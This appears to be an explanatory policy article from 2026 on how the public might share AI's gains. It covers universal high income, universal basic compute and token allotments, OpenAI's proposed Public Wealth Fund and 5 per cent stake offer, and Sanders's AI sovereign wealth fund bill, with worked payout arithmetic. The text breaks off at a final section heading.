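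Musk has gone furthest in favour of cheques. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 17 April 2026, 12 days before the Thompson interview came out, he wrote that a "Universal HIGH INCOME" from the federal government was the best way to deal with unemployment from AI. He argued that the payments would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would make the supply of goods and services grow far more than the money supply. Knight also quotes him as saying that there will be "no need to save money". If he is right about that, ordinary people have little reason to want shares.

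His point about inflation is partly sound. If an economy's output grows by 10 per cent in a year and people spend money at the usual pace, the government can create about 10 per cent more money without raising prices on average, and could distribute it as cheques. But it can do so again the next year only if output grows again. If growth slows, the government has to tax someone or let prices rise to keep the cheques as large. Large cheques could also push up the price of things that robots can't make more of, such as land in central London.

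Musk's forecast about work has been less consistent than his enthusiasm for the payment. At the White House in September 2026, he repeated his prediction of a universal high income and called it the most likely outcome (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). But at the same event he said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). If most people keep working, the case for paying everyone a high income is much weaker, and the reason for sharing AI's profits becomes fairness rather than people's need for money to live on.

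### The older case for spreading capital

The idea of responding to automation by spreading ownership is much older than OpenAI. James Meade, a British economist who later won a Nobel prize, argued in a 1964 book that automation could depress wages and leave most of a country's income with a small number of property owners. He thought welfare payments alone would leave the ownership of wealth too unequal. He wanted to spread property more widely, partly through taxes on gifts and inheritances that would encourage rich people to divide their fortunes, and he wanted the state to own some capital on everyone's behalf.

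Meade wanted this as well as a basic income. In later work he proposed that the state own about half of the nation's capital, leave private managers to run the companies, and use the income to pay every citizen an equal "social dividend". He valued private property because it gives people security and independence, which a dividend from the state may not. But he also thought that everyone should have some income that did not depend on a job or their own investments.

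The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, has revived the case for the AI era under the name "universal basic capital". Its co-founder Gardels argues that AI is separating the creation of wealth from jobs, so most new wealth will go to those who "own the robots". He wants everyone to have a savings or investment account, so all citizens share in the compounding returns that the richest tenth now enjoy.

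Accounts like these could leave people with assets, which OpenResearch's monthly cash payments did not do, but their success would depend on who paid for the assets. If the government used taxes to buy people shares at market prices, the accounts would redistribute wealth only as much as the taxes did. A poor family would benefit because richer people had paid for its shares, but it would also have benefited from the same amount of cash.

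Supporters of ownership can also make an argument about bargaining power, which Altman's worry about the balance between labour and capital supports. Workers have bargaining power because they can strike and because governments rely on the taxes they pay. If AI makes their work dispensable, they will have less of that power, and a generous tax on capital may be harder to win in 2040 than it is now. It could therefore be wise for people to acquire assets while employers and governments still need their labour and taxes.

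Property depends on law just as benefits do, so a government that could safely ignore most citizens could take their shares as well as their cheques. The shares would be harder to take if ordinary people held the same kind as rich investors, because any law that weakened one group's rights would weaken the other's. People who held a special class of public share, without votes or a market price, would not have these powerful allies.

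## Could people be given computing power instead of money?

Governments or AI companies could give people computing power, but most recipients would probably sell it. The scheme would then work as a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of AI. At early 2026 prices, the equal share Altman has described would be worth about $6 a year to each person on Earth. The scheme's main advantage over a fixed cheque is that people who use AI would keep their access if the price went up.

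### What Altman described

On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everybody would get a slice of the computing capacity behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. They could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying that people would get "not dollars but this like slice". He had already told the Lex Fridman Podcast that compute would be "the currency of the future". TechSpot noted that he gave no further details of how the slices would work.

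Altman described a version of this idea with specific numbers on Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend, in July 2025. A token is roughly a word of AI output. If the world generated 20 quintillion tokens a year, 12 quintillion would go to "the normal capitalistic system" and 8 quintillion would be divided equally among the world's 8 billion people. People could sell their tokens or pool them for something like an art project. He called this "a crazy idea" and "maybe" a bad one.

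It isn't clear what a holder would own. If a data centre serves a million holders and produces 10 trillion tokens a year, that is 10 million each. If better chips triple its output, someone who owns a share of the machines gets 30 million tokens, while someone with a right to 10 million tokens still gets 10 million. Someone with $10 of credit at the company that runs the data centre gets whatever that buys at the new prices.

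Owning a share of the machines looks like the best option, but chips use electricity and go out of date within a few years. The owners would have to pay for power and replacements unless someone else did.

The slice of computing power Altman described in 2024 sounds most like a share of one company's machines. In 2025 he described a claim on two-fifths of the world's AI output, regardless of who produces it. That claim would grow with the industry, which would address his complaint about fixed payments.

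### Checking the numbers

Altman told Von that everyone would get 1 trillion tokens, but dividing 8 quintillion tokens among 8 billion people gives each person 1 billion. Giving each person a trillion would take 8 × 10²¹ tokens, 400 times the total he had just imagined for the whole world. According to the investor Tunguz, Microsoft had just over 250 customers on course to use a trillion tokens a year. Under Altman's mistaken figure, every person on Earth would get as much AI as one of those customers uses.

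He said he was making the numbers up, so the error doesn't count against the idea. But actual production is far below even the smaller figure. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate from the technology newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 160 quadrillion a year. Altman's 20 quintillion is 125 times as much, and giving everyone a trillion tokens would take 50,000 times as much. Dividing two-fifths of the 160 quadrillion equally would give each person 8 million tokens a year.

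The true figure for late 2026 is probably higher. China alone passed 500 trillion tokens a day in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). That is about 180 quadrillion a year, more than the estimate for the whole world a few months earlier. Companies count tokens in different ways, so nobody can simply add up their totals.

The world might produce Altman's 20 quintillion tokens a year in the early 2030s. Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, reports a forecast of 317 billion tokens a second by 2030, or about 10 quintillion a year. Goldman Sachs expects only about 1.4 quintillion a year by mid-2030, according to the investment site I/O Fund. Epoch AI calculates that the newest Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second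 running a large open model, and that this capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, those chips and their successors would reach Altman's total between late 2028 and late 2031.

### What an allotment is worth

AI customers paid about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Exponential View figures that DeLong reproduces in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. Spread over 40 quadrillion tokens, that is 75 cents per million. Paying customers pay more than this on average, because the token total includes free tokens, such as those used for Google's search summaries.

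| Tokens per person per year | Value at 75 cents per million | Value after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion (what Altman said) | $750,000 | $75,000 |
| 1 billion (what his division gives) | $750 | $75 |
| 8 million (two-fifths of early 2026 output) | $6 | 60 cents |

The first row is impossible at these prices because eight billion allotments of $750,000 would cost $6 quadrillion, roughly 50 times the world's yearly output of goods and services.

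A tenfold price fall is a realistic test. The newsletter The AI Corner reports that Altman said the same intelligence gets ten times cheaper every year. However, the last column is based on people getting a fixed number of tokens. If they instead get a share of output, and output grows tenfold while the price falls tenfold, the 8 million tokens become 80 million and are still worth $6.

The value of an equal share therefore depends on how much the world spends on AI. Two-fifths of $120 billion a year is $48 billion, or $6 per person. For the share to be worth $1,000, AI customers would have to spend $20 trillion a year, about a sixth of the world economy.

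Somebody also has to pay for the computing power. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its models after paying to run them. If a company sells 100 units at $1 each and they cost 50 cents each to run, it keeps $50. If it has to give away 40 of them, it takes in $60, still spends $50 and keeps $10, which leaves much less for developing new models and building data centres. A company that sells at close to cost would have to raise its prices by about two-thirds to break even. Governments could buy the tokens instead, but they would need tax revenue to do it, and they could hand out that money as cash.

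### Three people with a billion tokens

Take the middle row of the table, a billion tokens a year for everyone, and consider a programmer, a cleaner and a farmer.

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI, or about 700 million each. At that rate, the programmer would use up her billion tokens in six weeks. But most of Meta's tokens were text that the models took as input, such as existing code, rather than text they generated. Altman described tokens as words "generated by an AI", and if only those count, her billion would last about three years. The designers of any real scheme would have to decide which tokens count before promising people a specific number.

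The cleaner asks a chatbot a few questions a week. Epoch AI models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens read and 1,000 written, so a billion tokens a year would cover about 300 requests a day. She sells nearly all her tokens for about $750, less the broker's fee. If the price then falls by 90%, she gets only $75 for next year's tokens, while her rent stays the same.

The farmer has no smartphone or internet connection. He is one of about 2.2 billion people who were offline in 2025, by the International Telecommunication Union's estimate. He can't use the tokens, and he can sell them only through a middleman, who knows their price while he doesn't. His village might pool its tokens to run a medical assistant at the local clinic, as Altman imagined people pooling them for art. But the clinic would also need an internet connection and someone to maintain the equipment, and the tokens wouldn't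 provide either.

A $750 cheque would be more useful to the cleaner and the farmer than the tokens. The programmer could spend it on tokens and be equally well off, provided their price hadn't risen.

### Resale and concentration

If most people resell, companies end up with most of the compute, much as they do now. In effect, the scheme would be a 40 per cent tax on AI output, collected in tokens and paid out as an uncertain amount of cash. Altman could rightly reply that resale doesn't harm people who want to use AI and lets everyone else get something. That is a good reason to allow resale, but it doesn't explain why a government should distribute tokens to people who want money.

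Letting people sell the entitlement itself causes a worse problem, as it does with shares. Someone who sells this year's tokens gets new ones next year, but if she sells all her future tokens, the buyer collects her share every year. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their rights to capital income, because the effect on inequality would otherwise collapse.

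Altman spoke only of people selling tokens, which suggests he meant the safer version. The cleaner would still have an understandable reason to sell in advance, since a buyer who promised her $500 a year for ten years would take on the risk of falling prices. A law could limit such contracts to a year or two, but that would leave her with the risk.

### A token of what?

Tokens are much less uniform than dollars. Altman told the infrastructure conference in March 2026 that they "may come from bigger or smaller models" and use more or less reasoning, which changes their price, according to Rev's transcript. In May, the Chinese developer Moonshot charged $4 per million tokens generated by its open model Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much, according to Epoch AI. At those prices, a billion generated tokens would cost $4,000 from Kimi K2.6 and $30,000 from GPT-5.5.

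At the low end, a billion tokens is worth much less. *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, handles 180 trillion tokens a day but has AI revenue of only about $4 billion a year. That is about 6 cents per million tokens, or $60 per billion, although ByteDance's count includes free use of its own apps. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $100 billion a year while selling outside developers far fewer tokens than ByteDance handles. A government that promised everyone a billion tokens could save a lot of money by choosing the worst model available.

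The same number of tokens also completes fewer tasks when people give AI larger jobs. The research firm Gartner estimates that agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, according to IT-Online. Agents often reread their earlier work at each step. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, agents sent 79 per cent of tokens in November 2026, up from 19 per cent a year earlier, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). As The Decoder pointed out about Google's totals, a token count mostly measures computing effort rather than practical value.

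A scheme could define the allotment by quality, for example as a number of hours with a model close to the best available. Someone would have to judge which models qualify and update the list every few months. The scheme could instead give everyone money to spend on any AI service. That would be simple and let recipients choose between suppliers, but it would be a cash payment with a restriction on its use.

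### Depending on the supplier

Weeks objects that people can't pay rent with compute, and that an allotment from a company makes them its customers rather than citizens receiving a public payment. Voters can replace a government that cuts their payments, but they have no vote on a company's terms of service.

This is a serious problem if the allotment is credit with one company. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy times. OpenAI has changed its terms too. Altman said in the All-In interview that the free version of ChatGPT had no ads, but by March 2026 he was listing ads among the company's new business models. Neither change was outrageous, since the companies were short of capacity or money. But people who relied on an allotment for part of their income would feel such changes much more.

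Recipients would depend less on any one supplier if every supplier had to accept their allotment, or if they could use open models such as Kimi, which many companies can run. They would still depend on the government to enforce the scheme, as they would with a cheque.

### Does wide access stop the rich from bidding up the price?

Altman's best argument for giving people compute is his warning that the rich will outbid everyone else for it if it stays scarce. An allotment would protect people against that in a way that a fixed cash payment would not.

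| Price per million tokens | A billion tokens sell for | A $750 cheque buys |
|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | $7,500 | 100 million tokens |
| 75 cents | $750 | 1 billion tokens |
| 7.5 cents | $75 | 10 billion tokens |

If the price of computing power rises tenfold, a programmer with a fixed allotment can keep working, while one with a cheque loses nine-tenths of her access. But the cheque would buy ten times as much if the price fell tenfold, so cash is the better choice for anyone who believes Altman's forecasts that AI will keep getting cheaper.

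But an allotment would not keep the price down. Rich buyers could still offer $7.50, and most holders would accept, though the money would go to the cleaner instead of the data centre's owner. Banning resale would keep two-fifths of the compute away from rich buyers, but much of it would sit idle, and they would bid even more for the rest. Altman also warned in March against "central planning decisions" about who gets scarce compute, and reserving two-fifths of it for the public would be a very large one. His other remedy, building more data centres, would lower the price for everybody.

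Computing power could become scarce. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, about three times as fast as the capacity to produce them, though it calls its figures highly uncertain. It therefore expects the best models to become more expensive, and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones that soon match today's best. An allotment of the most advanced AI could then gain value while one good enough for ordinary questions lost value. The advanced allotment would be useful mainly to programmers and others with demanding work, and everyone else would have a good reason to sell theirs.

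### Free access so far

No government is known to have given its whole population a tradable share of computing power. The closest programmes offer free use of a particular product. In February 2025, Estonia and OpenAI announced that secondary-school students and teachers would get a version of ChatGPT made for education, beginning with the 10th and 11th grades. That November, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, though this was a company promotion rather than public policy. British newspapers reported in August 2025 that Altman and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had discussed giving everyone in Britain the more expensive ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion, or about £29 per person.

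OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper goes further in principle by proposing a "Right to AI". Weeks says the paper likens this to access to electricity and the internet. It could help a student who can't afford a subscription, and it would cost much less than a basic income. But a student with free ChatGPT can't sell the access, borrow against it or collect any of OpenAI's profits. If AI takes over the work she is training for, she will still need an income.

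## What has been proposed for giving the public shares in AI companies?

OpenAI has proposed a national fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth AI produces, and has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants a law that would transfer half of every large AI company to the public. Other proposals would put shares into individual accounts. None of these plans is known to have taken effect by early December 2026, and only Sanders has published rules for most of the steps needed to get wealth from a company to a household.

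### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI released the policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026, the day of Altman's online event. The Public Wealth Fund is one of the 20 proposals in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. OpenAI describes it in only a few sentences, which Gardels quotes. The fund would buy a wide range of long-term assets in AI companies and other businesses that use AI. Its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", including people who own no shares now. Governments and the industry would decide together where the initial capital comes from.

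OpenAI did not specify the fund's size, what it or anyone else would contribute, or the payout rate. It also did not explain who would choose the investments or vote the shares. The Decoder pointed out that the paper does not say how the fund would be financed, but others have described possible sources. Fortune reported in April that AI companies would supply part of the initial money, Semafor described a fund of "donated equity", and Gardels pointed to the yearly tax, paid in shares, that Altman proposed in 2021.

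Who pays depends on how the public gets the shares. If companies donate $100 billion of shares, their existing shareholders pay. If the government borrows $100 billion at 4 per cent interest to buy shares, taxpayers owe $4 billion a year, and the public gains only if the shares earn more than that. In 2025, Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draft plans for a national wealth fund. Economists from left and right warned that a government with a deficit would have to borrow more to pay for one, according to Prospect. Donated shares avoid that problem, which may be part of their appeal in Washington.

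But a donation of shares from AI companies would not be enough to create the fund that OpenAI described. A fund that received only OpenAI shares would depend on how one company performs. To spread its risk, the fund would have to sell some of those shares and buy shares in other companies, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

The same paper also proposes making existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, work properly at scale, then adding support that expands automatically when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. This support could be cash, training or wage insurance. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the thresholds, and the choice of indicator would matter a great deal. If the trigger were a national unemployment rate of 6 per cent, for example, nobody would have received anything in November 2026, when the rate was 4.0 per cent,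 even though young people in exposed occupations had already fallen behind. A trigger based on employment in particular occupations could have started payments much earlier, but an ordinary downturn might also set it off.

This is emergency support rather than a basic income, since it would shrink when the disruption passed. OpenAI has not asked governments to choose between cash and ownership. According to The Decoder, the company also suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, on companies' "sustained AI-driven returns" and on automated labour. Any of these taxes could fund cash payments.

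OpenAI calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper. It received more than 400 responses and in August awarded $1 million to 14 outside projects, which it describes in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One grant went to the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank in Brussels, to compare social wealth funds with employee ownership, pension-based ownership and other models. The results are due in 2027. OpenAI was discussing an actual stake with the White House well before it funded any research into which kind of ownership works best.

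### From a private pitch to a 5 per cent offer

Altman first offered the Trump administration equity in OpenAI in 2025, according to a person familiar with the talks who spoke to Semafor. He had in mind a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for American children. Semafor didn't explain how the two would be combined, but one possibility is a single national fund that credits part of its returns to each person's account. The 2025 date is a little uncertain, because The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) says both that the talks had lasted more than a year by July 2026 and that Altman first raised the idea "early this year".

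On 1 June 2026, Sanders told the Senate that he wanted a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to Thomson Reuters. Semafor reported that Altman was due to see him two days later, during a visit to Capitol Hill that also included meetings with the House leaders of both parties. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) describe the meeting with Sanders as a private overture from Altman. People familiar with it told UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, that Altman supported public ownership of AI companies but did not agree with Sanders's proposal. Sanders later called the meeting a "good discussion" and Altman a "good politician", but said that the companies' interests were not aligned with those of ordinary Americans, Fortune (2026) reported.

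That same week, *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, from the Washington news site NOTUS, revealed that the administration was interested too. On Friday 5 June, Trump told reporters that he would soon discuss the idea with the big AI companies. According to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026), Trump described it as a "partnership", and the legal mechanism was unclear for both his plan and Sanders's. Trump also told reporters that Americans could benefit from AI's success and that "by doing that, they're going to like it better". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) noted that he was speaking of voluntary stakes, whereas Sanders wanted to compel the companies.

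Trump's cabinet had not settled on a design. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, according to Mueller's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (2026). In mid-June the White House still had not said how much of each company it wanted or what it would do with the shares.

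On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. That would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. OpenAI had proposed that other American AI companies give similar stakes, but it was unclear whether they would agree, according to GMA Network's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would go ahead alone if they refused. A source told Axios that the conversations were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

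Altman once wanted the law to require much more than this offer. Under his 2021 plan, a large company would have owed 5 per cent after two years and kept paying after that.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders published his bill on 18 June. Its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a tax on companies that receive at least $200 million a year from AI services, AI computing infrastructure, AI data centres or advanced robotics. They would owe half their equity 90 days after the bill became law, or within 90 days of crossing the threshold if they did so later. The Treasury would pass the shares to a new American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund.

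The test is based on receipts rather than profits, so a company that loses money would still have to pay. Some of the best-known AI developers have lost a lot of money. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, in which case a tax on its profits would raise nothing that year.

The threshold would give smaller companies a reason to limit their sales. Suppose a robotics company has sales of $199 million and a market value of $4 billion. If it sells another $1 million of robots, its owners lose shares worth $2 billion. They would do better to turn customers away or split the company in two. The bill would penalise companies that underpay and require anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI products or services to report the purchase, so the tax authorities could spot sellers who hide their sales. But these rules would not catch a company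 that really did limit its sales. A tax that rose gradually with sales would avoid most of this problem.

The phrase "50% of all outstanding equity interests" could also mean two things. If the owners of a company with 1,000 shares surrender 500, the fund owns half the company. If the company instead creates 500 new shares for the fund, the fund owns 500 out of 1,500, or a third. Sanders clearly intends the public to own half, so if the company issued new shares, it would have to create 1,000.

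Many AI developers are parts of larger companies. Google, for instance, belongs to a group that earns most of its money from advertising. The bill would give such companies 90 days to separate their AI and non-AI businesses, and the public would get a stake only in the AI business. Ninety days is very short for a corporate break-up, and the boundary would be hard to draw. Google's search engine uses AI to write summaries, so someone would have to decide whether search is an AI business. The bill's definition of computing infrastructure also seems to cover makers of AI chips, not just companies that develop models.

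A company couldn't easily escape the tax by moving its headquarters abroad, because the tax would still apply if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's holdings at $7 trillion at current valuations. In it, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promised everyone in America a first annual payment of more than $1,000. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly gives this as a monthly sum.) The office also claimed that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not. This is misleading. The government couldn't lose money on shares it hadn't paid for, but a fund that owned half of a company would bear half of any fall in its value, and payments to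 households would shrink too.

### After the midterm elections

The Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections have not brought either plan close to completion. By then, the federal government had announced more than $30 billion of investments in nearly 50 deals, according to figures from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, cited in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* (Harder, 2026). Harder says the investments are in semiconductors, critical minerals and energy, and names no AI developer among the recipients. There is no public sign that discussion of OpenAI's offer has led to an agreement.

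Roll Call (2026) wrote in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. Even a friendlier Congress would need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto.

Democrats also disagree about public stakes. Jennifer Granholm, who was energy secretary under President Biden, told Harder that the government might take "a little bit of an ownership slice" for national security or competitiveness. Sean Casten, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, called buying stakes in public companies "so, so, so dangerous", because he couldn't see how a future president would sell the government's Intel shares without crashing their price. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an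 investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reported in October that progressives, looking ahead to the 2028 election, were considering how to use government stakes for their own goals.

The elections may affect the voluntary plan as much as the compulsory one. If accepting a donation of shares requires an act of Congress, as Axios thinks likely, Trump will now need more votes from Democrats, who might ask for voting rights on the shares or a guaranteed payout in return.

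Trump's September proposal to pay Americans a $5,000 "dividend" appears to be unrelated to AI shares. He called it a reward for voters who had endured the Biden administration and said that "growth" would pay for it, according to ABC News' *Trump defends proposed $5,000 dividend as 'reward'* (2026). Spending on AI adds to growth, but money from general tax revenue isn't a return on shares. OpenAI's offer couldn't have covered the payments either, since giving $5,000 to all 250 million American adults would cost $1.25 trillion, about 29 times the value of the stake that OpenAI discussed.

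### A gift compared with a tax

| | Reported OpenAI offer | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| How the public gets shares | Companies donate them | A one-time tax takes them |
| Size of the stake | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Companies | OpenAI, plus other leading developers if they agree | Every company with at least $200 million a year in AI receipts |
| Legal authority | Probably needs an act of Congress | The bill itself, if it passes and survives in court |
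| Votes | No terms reported | A seven-member commission votes the shares |
| Board seats | No terms reported | One in Sanders's first announcement, none in the bill's summary |
| Use of returns | Payments to citizens or deposits in accounts | Direct payments, plus services such as health care and housing |

The government needs authority to take shares in a company, even if the company offers them. Axios notes that the government's 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, the chipmaker, relied on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. No comparable law covers AI developers.

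Sanders's bill would itself give the government the legal authority it needs, but the companies would certainly sue. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states according to their population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a handful of companies. The bill calls the levy an "excise tax", apparently to avoid this rule, and the courts would have to decide whether it is one. Shareholders could also argue that the government would be taking their property without compensation. A voluntary gift of shares would avoid both arguments, though shareholders who disliked it might sue the company's directors.

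The two plans differ most in the power they would give the public. An owner of 5 per cent of a company's votes can't block anything the other shareholders want, and the government might not get any votes. An owner of 50 per cent can block any decision that needs a majority, and needs only one other shareholder's support to pass one.

A fund that owned half of a company's shares might not have half of the votes, because founders often hold a special class of shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 900 ordinary shares with one vote each and 100 founder's shares with ten votes each, for a total of 1,900 votes. A fund that received 500 ordinary shares would own half the company but have only 26 per cent of the votes. The bill seems intended to prevent this by requiring companies to hand over shares "in exact proportion" to those outstanding. The fund would then get 450 ordinary shares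 and 50 founder's shares, which carry 950 votes, or half the total.

A new body called the Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast those votes. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Besides a chair and a vice chair, the members would be people who represent labour, privacy and public safety or have expertise in AI safety and in managing large funds. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI and copyright, the version Sanders first announced would also have given the government a voting seat on each company's board. The summary of the bill mentions only voting shares.

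The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and these goals will sometimes conflict. Suppose a company wants to sell a system that replaces 10,000 customer-service workers. Blocking the sale would protect those workers, but approving it would raise the fund's value and so the payments to everyone else. The summary doesn't rank the five goals, so the decision would depend on who the commission's members were.

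The payments could also weaken the public's control. The fund would pay the Treasury 5 per cent of its market value each year, and if the companies paid no dividends, it would have to sell 5 per cent of its shares each year to raise the money. Its half of each company would fall to 47.5 per cent after one year and about 30 per cent after ten. Dividends would slow this, but the fund's stake would also shrink whenever a company issued shares to new investors. Sanders wants the shares to provide both income and control, but in a young industry that reinvests its profits, the fund may have to give up some of one to get the other.

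### Accounts in people's own names

Bessent prefers Trump Accounts, through which individuals would own the shares instead of the government. OpenAI has been receptive to this design. Axios reported that OpenAI's offer might involve putting shares into the accounts or "some other vehicle". The critical Oligarch Watch newsletter *An AI Trojan Horse* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had suggested a similar structure for the fund.

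The Treasury could add donated AI shares to the $1,000 it already deposits for each eligible child, or pool the shares and credit each account with an equal part. The government would then have no large block of shares to vote, and a future legislature could not easily spend the returns on something else. But the public would lose any influence over the companies, unless account holders could instruct someone to vote on their behalf.

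The accounts can hold only index funds, which buy small amounts of many companies' shares, so Congress would have to change the rules before anyone could put OpenAI shares into them directly. That change might not be necessary, because the funds will buy some OpenAI stock if the company goes public and joins a major stock index. Children would then own a small stake in OpenAI, but their accounts would have bought it at the market price.

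Adults would need a separate scheme. If AI shares went only to the children who get the deposit, those born from 2025 to 2028, about 14 million people would benefit, or 4 per cent of the population.

Anthropic has proposed accounts that deal with this better. Axios describes them as "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", meaning that everyone would receive assets in advance instead of relying on the government to redistribute income later. Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI would have priority, which would help the translator in the earlier example. But somebody would have to decide who counts as exposed, and some exposed workers may get higher pay instead of losing their jobs.

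### One share, from company to household

If OpenAI had a billion shares worth $852 each, matching its March valuation, it would need to create about 52.6 million new ones to give the public 5 per cent. Each share, old or new, would then be worth about $809. The new shares would have to go through six steps before a household received any money from them.

1. **OpenAI creates the share.** No published term states whether it would carry a vote, or which of the company's shareholders would have to approve the gift. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it would give the public more shares when it raised money from new investors. If it later increased its total number of shares by a quarter and gave the public none of them, the 5 per cent stake would become 4 per cent.

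2. **The government accepts it.** Someone has to hold the share on the public's behalf, but no law says whether that would be the Treasury, the Commerce Department or a new fund. Sanders's bill does settle this, by placing the fund in the Treasury under the commission's management.

3. **A manager looks after it.** The manager needs rules on when to vote, when to sell and what to publish. The government's existing stakes show how much can go missing. Fortune (2026) found that no public securities filings exist for its holdings in private companies, and that federal budget rules were designed mostly for grants and loans. Jonathan Hillman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, told Harder that a federal chief investment officer should oversee such investments and their eventual sale.

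4. **The share produces cash.** OpenAI has been losing money, so it is unlikely to pay a dividend soon. The manager could sell the share, but it has no daily market price unless the company lists on a stock exchange, and nobody has proposed a payout rate for the donated stake. Intel shows how far a gain on paper can be from a payment. Its shares rose by nearly 400 per cent in the year or so after the government bought in, according to Axios, yet that alone put no money in anyone's pocket. Sanders's payout rate of 5 per cent answers part of this, but his fund would still need a way to value private companies before it could work out 5 per cent of their worth.

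5. **Congress releases the money.** Under the Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury unless Congress has approved the spending by law. Congress could pass a permanent rule that pays households automatically, or it could decide every year, as Alaska's legislature does with its fund. Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund's money to bail out AI companies. But its summary doesn't fix how much would go to direct payments and how much to health care, housing and education, so a later Congress could reduce the cheques without touching the fund.

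6. **The household receives a payment.** OpenAI's paper promises a stake to "every citizen", which would exclude permanent residents, who qualify for Alaska's dividend. Sanders's office promises payments to "everyone in America". Neither has settled whether parents would collect their children's money, whether the payment would count as taxable income, or whether it could reduce other benefits. That last question matters most to poor families. A mother who receives food assistance might lose part of it because of the payment, unless Congress told the programme to ignore the money. OpenResearch's cash experiment avoided this kind of risk by leaving some benefit recipients out, but a national scheme meant for everyone couldn't do that.

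## How much would each person receive?

A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $7 a year at the company's latest valuation. A half stake in every large AI company, which Sanders wants, would pay about $820. A UBI of $1,000 a month would pay $12,000 a year, more than the public could get from AI companies at today's valuations even if it owned all of them.

### The formula

The same calculation applies to any fund:

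**yearly payment per person = fund value × payout rate ÷ number of recipients**

A fund worth $1 billion that pays out 4 per cent a year to 100,000 people gives each of them $400.

The payout rate determines how long the fund lasts. If its investments earn 7 per cent a year and prices rise by 3 per cent, the fund can pay out about 4 per cent a year and keep its buying power. Paying out 10 per cent would halve its buying power in under 11 years. Funds meant to last therefore usually pay out between 3 and 5 per cent. Norway's government aims to spend about 3 per cent of its oil fund a year, Alaska's legislature can draw up to 5 per cent, and American law requires most private foundations to distribute about 5 per cent.

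This is a problem for Altman's argument. If output per person grows by 2 per cent a year, a payment that only keeps up with prices falls behind the economy, just as a fixed cheque would. For the payment to keep pace, the fund in the example would have to reinvest half of its 4 per cent return, and the first payment would be half as large. People can have a generous payment now or one that grows with the economy, unless the shares return much more than 4 per cent a year after inflation, as Altman presumably expects AI shares to do.

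### What today's companies would pay

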